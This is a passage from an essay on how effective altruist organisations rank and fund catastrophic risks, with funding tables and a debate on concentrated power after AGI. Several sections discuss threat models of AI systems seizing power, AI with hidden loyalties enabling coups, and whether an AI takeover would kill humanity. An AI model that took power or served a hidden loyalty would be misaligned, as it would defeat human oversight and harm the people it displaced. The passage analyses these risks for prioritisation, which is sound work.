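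Clatterbuck also considered people who don't simply maximise expected value. Those who most want to avoid the worst outcomes may favour existential-risk work even more strongly, provided it is unlikely to backfire. Those who dislike making no difference or betting on unknown probabilities tend to prefer global health. She suggested that, within existential-risk work, protective equipment and air filtration would suit all these attitudes, since they have predictable benefits even if no extreme pandemic occurs. Hunting for dangerous viruses could have a higher expected value, but the findings might help someone cause a pandemic. She warned that these examples were speculative.

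Rethink Priorities later released a portfolio tool, which divides a budget among causes according to their cost-effectiveness, how quickly returns diminish, and the donor's attitude to risk. Both tools help users find which assumptions a decision depends on. But they compare broad causes, and Clatterbuck presented no test of whether adding an overlooked threat to a list would change the order of the others.

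The allocation example suggests what such a test might find. Suppose researchers identify a third threat with a 0.5% risk and $1 million of spending, as tractable as the other two. It is the least dangerous of the three, but the next dollar would do 2.5 times as much good there as on the 1% threat, and 25 times as much as on the 10% threat. Its advantage over the 1% threat would disappear once its funding reached $2.5 million. If nobody yet knew how to reduce the new threat, the first grant should probably pay for research into whether anything could be done.

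## What effective altruist organisations have done

Since 2020 the largest organisations in effective altruism have moved much of their money and attention towards AI. They now consider more ways AI could ruin the future, but work less on threats unrelated to AI.

### 80,000 Hours' lists

In 2016, 80,000 Hours scored ten problem areas on a scale where a gap of two points meant a tenfold difference. According to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, risks from AI came first and health in developing countries last, a difference of more than a thousandfold.

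By 2020, 80,000 Hours recommended seven problems: AI, pandemics, nuclear security, extreme climate change and the three broader ones that Aird thought were among the best ways to deal with unlisted threats. In June that year, *Problem areas beyond 80,000 Hours' current priorities* (Koehler, 2020) listed 17 more issues that might turn out to be just as pressing. Many of the organisation's advisers guessed that 5% to 20% of the effective altruism movement's resources should go to issues the movement had mostly ignored, and 80,000 Hours thought the actual share was well below that.

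Some of the 17 have since moved up. Great power conflict now has its own entry on the main list, and the governance of outer space appears among the challenges linked to AI. A narrower entry on people using AI to seize power replaced stable totalitarianism, the danger of a dictatorship that never ends. Atomic-scale manufacturing and civilisation's ability to recover from disasters have not reached the main list.

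In March 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AGI. It explained in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and that people still had time to influence it before laws and norms were in place. It would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and would be more selective about the other jobs it listed on its job board. It admitted that this would leave other causes more neglected, and suggested that somebody start a separate advice service for careers in biosecurity or nuclear security.

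One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that if AI levelled off, 80,000 Hours could lose the credibility it had built over a decade of covering many causes. AI hasn't levelled off so far, but the harm to other causes doesn't depend on whether it does.

The list changed three months later, as 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) describes.

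| Problem | Among the seven in 2020? | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems taking power | Yes, as risks from AI | First |
| People using AI to seize power | No | Second |
| Catastrophic pandemics | Yes | Third |
| Five emerging challenges linked to AI | No | Fourth, as a group |
| War between great powers | No | Fifth |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Part of great power war |
| Factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health | No | Sixth to eighth |
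| Climate change | Yes | Ninth |
| Institutional decisions, global priorities research, building effective altruism | Yes, as three problems | Removed |

The five emerging challenges are the moral status of digital minds, humanity gradually giving up control to AI, AI tools that help people make decisions, the governance of space, and catastrophic weapons made with AI.

Ord's table had a row for nuclear war but none for war between great powers, whereas this list includes nuclear war under war between great powers. 80,000 Hours merged the two because the most worrying wars between great powers would involve nuclear weapons. It removed the three broad problems because it found them hard to rank against the dangers they are meant to help with, though it said they were still very important. But the list no longer has any entry meant to help with threats that nobody has identified.

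80,000 Hours still accepts that diminishing returns and the value of exploration are reasons to spread people across problems, and it readily applies this reasoning within AI. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, it estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks. It thinks an extra person might be more useful working on AI-enabled power grabs than on AI takeover, because so few people work on power grabs.

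The same could be true of some danger unrelated to AI, but 80,000 Hours no longer investigates such dangers. Its stated reasons are its small staff and its belief that AGI may come soon. That is a reasonable choice for one organisation, but students who use the list to choose a career may think it is a survey of every threat.

### Where the largest funder's money goes

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder connected to the movement. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, up more than 50% from 2024. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the amounts for AI and biosecurity.

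| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and training | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity budgets both roughly doubled in 2025. AI received 5.6 times as much as biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

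By Ord's estimates, AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. If the two threats are equally tractable and returns are logarithmic, AI should get three times as much money from all sources combined. 80,000 Hours puts annual funding for preventing engineered pandemics at $1 billion to $2 billion, so AI should get $3 billion to $6 billion. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists four large donors that together expected to give about $1.7 billion in 2026, up from about $490 million in 2025. That total leaves out safety spending by governments and AI companies, which could be large. Still, someone who accepts Ord's numbers can't easily object that these donors give AI too much compared with pandemics. By the superforecasters' estimates, AI should get an even larger share, since they thought it 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction.

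The amount that goes to other threats is much harder to defend. Coefficient Giving has a third fund, *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, for work outside its AI and biosecurity programmes. The fund has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million, mostly for academic research, career changes and the effective altruism movement itself, rather than for a programme on threats such as nuclear war and volcanoes. Coefficient Giving says its work on catastrophic risk concentrates on AI and biology.

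Berger was once sceptical of his colleagues' work on AI. He writes that for several years he half expected AI progress to slow down, and was repeatedly wrong. He now gives AI as an example of how early grants for a speculative danger can prove worthwhile. In 2019 his organisation gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first group and now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year. It reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.

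This example supports making small, early grants to address threats that few people take seriously. But Berger chose it because it succeeded, so to estimate the value of the next such grant, a funder would also need to count the similar grants that achieved nothing.

Coefficient Giving's main constraint is now staff time, which may explain some of the neglect of small fields. Suppose a $50 million grant in a large field and a $500,000 grant in a small one each take an employee a month. Even if each dollar does ten times as much good in the small field, the larger grant does ten times as much good overall. A funder with plenty of money and few staff can therefore sensibly ignore a small field that would be ideal for a donor with less to give.

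### Threats with fewer supporters

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, gave about $34.2 million to 89 organisations in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the money by what each organisation had done in the previous two years:

| Cause | Best estimate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | 7% |
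| Other catastrophic risks | $161,000 | 0.5% |
| Various other causes | $2.1 million | 6% |

Some organisations work on several causes, so the estimate for other catastrophic risks could range from $30,000 to $292,000. The post reports an impression that the fund used to spend more on nuclear war and general resilience, but it didn't analyse earlier years in the same depth.

People disagree about whether non-AI work has lost funding overall. When a reader of *Historical EA funding data* suspected that it had, the author quickly checked Open Philanthropy's grants and found that AI funding had grown, while funding for other catastrophic risks had stayed at about the level of the previous five years. Another reader couldn't see how this fitted with the decline of the best-known research groups. ALLFED, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute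 had all shrunk, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had closed, though not explicitly for lack of funding.

Both could be right, because the check covered only one funder, whose other spending in this area was largely on biology. A group that studied nuclear winter could lose its support from smaller funders without changing that funder's totals.

ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, studies how people could eat after a catastrophe that blocked sunlight or disabled industry. Its *2023 ALLFED marginal funding appeal* describes a project to model a nuclear war that sends 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere and cuts the calories from crops by 80% to 90%. ALLFED had also outlined national response plans for the United States, Australia and Argentina.

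In 2025 ALLFED asked for $800,000 in its *ALLFED emergency appeal* to avoid cutting its budget in half. In a later appeal, *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food*, it said that since 2024 most funders of work on catastrophic risk had moved the vast majority of their efforts to AI and to biological threats made worse by AI, while others were replacing American health aid. By then ALLFED had cut its work by half, although it had begun to collaborate with the Australian government and had opened discussions about policy in Southeast Asia and Brazil.

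The Survival and Flourishing Fund's spending fits ALLFED's account, although a charity that is asking for money has a reason to blame fashion instead of its own results. ALLFED needed about 1/440 of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in August 2026. This doesn't prove anyone should have paid it, because a funder who expects AI to transform the world within a few years will value preparations for a nuclear winter in 2060 much less. For a donor who doubts that forecast, emergency food may be a better opportunity now than in 2020, since fewer people are funding it.

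Some new funders have supported work to reduce nuclear risk since the MacArthur Foundation withdrew. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes its 2025 grants in *Reducing global catastrophic risks*. It concentrated on competition between the United States, Russia and China, and paid for diplomatic channels, research and ways to limit the damage if something goes wrong. Where it couldn't find a suitable project, it helped to create one. Grants like these address great-power conflict, which Ord treated as a risk factor, and could reduce several dangers at once.

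Volcanoes have attracted research but little money from the movement. In 2022 the volcanologists Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani argued in *Nature* that the world was badly unprepared for a huge eruption. They put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption, the size of Tambora's in 1815, at about 1 in 6 this century. Such an eruption could cause famines without coming close to ending civilisation, so it matters more to people concerned with all global catastrophes than to those concerned only with existential ones. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $161,000 to all other catastrophic risks combined, including any volcano research it may have supported.

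People have also searched systematically for new causes. In 2020 Nuño Sempere compiled a big list of cause candidates from suggestions across the Effective Altruism Forum, and 80,000 Hours still recommends it to readers who want ideas beyond its own. The list came with no funding, and it is hard to tell whether any funder acted on it. The threat from mirror bacteria drew a clearer response. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Coefficient Giving's head of biosecurity, took up the problem, and specialists produced a detailed warning. To get an overlooked threat addressed, an advocate inside a funding organisation may be more useful than a place on a list.

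The movement's members have had wider interests than its AI spending suggests. Respondents to Rethink Priorities' 2020 survey of effective altruists rated global poverty and AI highest, and those most involved in the movement leaned more towards longtermist causes. A rough breakdown in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* puts about half of the money that effective-giving groups raise and distribute in global health and about 30% in catastrophic risks, up from about 20% in 2024. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell account for around 80% of the total, so these shares reflect those two organisations more than ordinary donors.

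### Beyond extinction

While funding for threats other than AI shrank in several places, researchers added new dangers to the list of AI risks. Much of this work came from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford whose staff include the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. 80,000 Hours names Forethought and Coefficient Giving as two of its main sources of advice.

In 2025 Forethought published a report on AI-enabled coups. A leader who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a head of government or a company's executives might be able to rule without them. Forethought identified three dangers: AI that is loyal only to a leader, AI with loyalties that nobody else can detect, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful systems.

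MacAskill gave a more general argument in a series of essays called *Better Futures* the same year. He thinks longtermists have paid too much attention to whether humanity survives and too little to how good the future is if it does. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation achieves on average 10% of the value it could. The expected value of the future, as a share of the best possible, is:

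0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

If civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of its potential, the expected value of the future is 0.08 on a scale where 1 is full potential. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10. Ensuring that any surviving civilisation achieved its full potential would raise it to 0.80, which is 36 times as large an improvement. But nobody knows how to bring about either result, and preventing a pandemic is a far clearer task than making civilisation achieve its potential. The 10% is also a guess that depends on what counts as a good future, and people with different values would choose very different numbers.

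In May 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why longtermists had become less focused on extinction. Its author thought there was a strong reason to prioritise extinction, because it is permanent. The effects of most other actions fade within years or centuries, whereas preventing extinction could matter for as long as humanity lasts. The author talked to people about the change and collected three reasons for it:

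- Language models have turned out to understand human wishes quite well, so an AI with completely alien goals seems less likely than it did ten years ago.
- AI has improved fast but not overnight. This could give a small group time to plan how to control it before governments adapt.
- The American government seems less willing to regulate AI for safety, and less respectful of the limits on its own power, than people had expected.

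The author thought these were good reasons to move some effort from AI takeover to concentrated human power. AGI might also make a dictatorship permanent, since dictatorships have often ended with the dictator's death, which advanced technology might prevent. But new technology has also frequently overturned the balance of power.

Other explanations for the change would not justify it. The turmoil on OpenAI's board made the danger of ambitious executives vivid, and people outside longtermism readily share the concern about concentrated power. The author now gives dangers short of extinction somewhat more priority than before, but worries that this is partly deference to the prevailing mood. titotal had offered much the same explanation for AI's position at the top of the list.

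### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill replied that AI safety was never mainly about extinction in the sense that matters to longtermists. He thinks that if AI takes control from humanity, the human species will probably continue, and AI will almost certainly spread to other stars. Even if a pandemic killed everyone, another species capable of technology would probably evolve on Earth. He therefore thinks there is a less than 1% chance that an event before 2100 will stop life from Earth ever reaching the stars. But he thinks it is more likely than not that some event by then will meaningfully change how good the long-term future is, though he would give a lower probability for events whose effects people could predict.

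His figure of less than 1% is compatible with a high risk of human extinction, because he counts AI as a continuation of life from Earth. Most people would not find AI's survival reassuring if humans died out.

He also argued that the new interest in concentrated power was partly a correction. By his estimate, effective altruists and the AI safety community still devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, to AI safety as to AI-enabled concentration of power. If returns are logarithmic and the two problems are equally tractable, the next dollar would do more good if spent on concentrated power, even if that problem were only a fifth as serious as AI takeover. It would do twice as much good at a ratio of 10 to 1, and 20 times as much at 100 to 1.

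As evidence that priorities had shifted, he reported a poll he ran in February 2026 at a meeting called the Existential Security Summit. He asked people where they would send a very capable person who could work productively on anything, and combined their rankings:

| Place | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | People using AI to concentrate power |
| 2 | Misaligned AI that seeks power |
| 3= | AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decisions |
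| 3= | Governance after AGI |
| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | The character of AI systems |
| 7 | The welfare and rights of AI systems |
| 8 | Acausal trade (cooperation between agents that can't communicate) |
| 9 | Governance of space |

Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of those at the meeting. He combined their answers with a Borda count, which gives each area points for its place in each person's ranking. If one respondent had moved an area from last place to first, its average place would have improved by half a position, which could have changed the order of two areas with similar scores.

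The poll asked where the next person should be assigned, so an area could rank first because few people work on it, even if it was not the greatest danger. The nine areas did not include nuclear war or climate change.

### Would an AI takeover kill everyone?

Other readers disputed MacAskill's claim that humans would probably survive an AI takeover. One thought there were compelling arguments that extinction was the most likely result. Another said that even a very violent takeover seemed less likely to kill a third of humanity than to kill under 5% or over 95%. MacAskill replied that he put the chance of the species surviving past 2100 after a takeover at more than 50%, and perhaps at 80% or higher.

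He argues that keeping people alive would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. He estimates that human civilisation uses about one ten-trillionth of the resources in the solar system. Even if most AI systems didn't care about people at all, a few that cared slightly could spare enough for some humans to live. They might do it out of nostalgia, to keep a promise, or because they wanted people for experiments.

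People who expect AI to cause extinction need not assume that it would hate humans. The forum post repeats the familiar argument that an AI could have a use for the atoms people are made of. An AI might also kill people early on, when they could still resist it and it had access to only a tiny part of the solar system. MacAskill's calculation is more convincing for an AI that has already defeated humanity than for one that is still fighting it. The calculation also offers little comfort to most people now alive, because the species would survive even if only a few thousand of them did.

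Reading MacAskill should make a person who cares only about extinction much less worried about AI, but it gives no reason to change an estimate of existential risk that uses Ord's definition. Suppose Ord's 10% for AI consists entirely of permanent takeovers, and that humanity survives 80% of them. The risk of extinction from AI is then 2%, but the existential risk is still 10%.

### More threats, or more outcomes of one?

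One could describe all this as a much wider list of threats. AI takeover and human power grabs have different causes, and the same remedy won't work for both. Perfectly obedient AI systems would remove most of the danger of takeover, but they would be ideal for a president who wanted to rule without soldiers or officials. Laws that stop one company or leader from controlling the most powerful AI might prevent a coup without making the AI any safer. The welfare of digital minds differs even more, since AI systems could suffer in huge numbers while remaining completely under human control.

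Effective altruists may instead have divided one threat into several outcomes. Nearly all the new entries depend on very capable AI arriving fairly soon. Six of the nine areas in MacAskill's poll are explicitly about AI, and 80,000 Hours lists a group of five AI challenges beneath two larger AI entries. If AI progress stalled for 30 years, most of these problems would become less urgent at the same time.

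Work on AI takeover and work on human power grabs depend on the same assumption, so both could turn out to be premature. Splitting money between them protects a planner only against being wrong about which risk is worse.

The second reading seems closer to the truth if the question is whether the movement now pays more attention to unlikely but extreme outcomes in general. The movement has become better at noticing what it could have missed about AI, which is an improvement if AI is as important as its members think. But this offers little protection if they are wrong about AI, or if the next catastrophe has nothing to do with AI.
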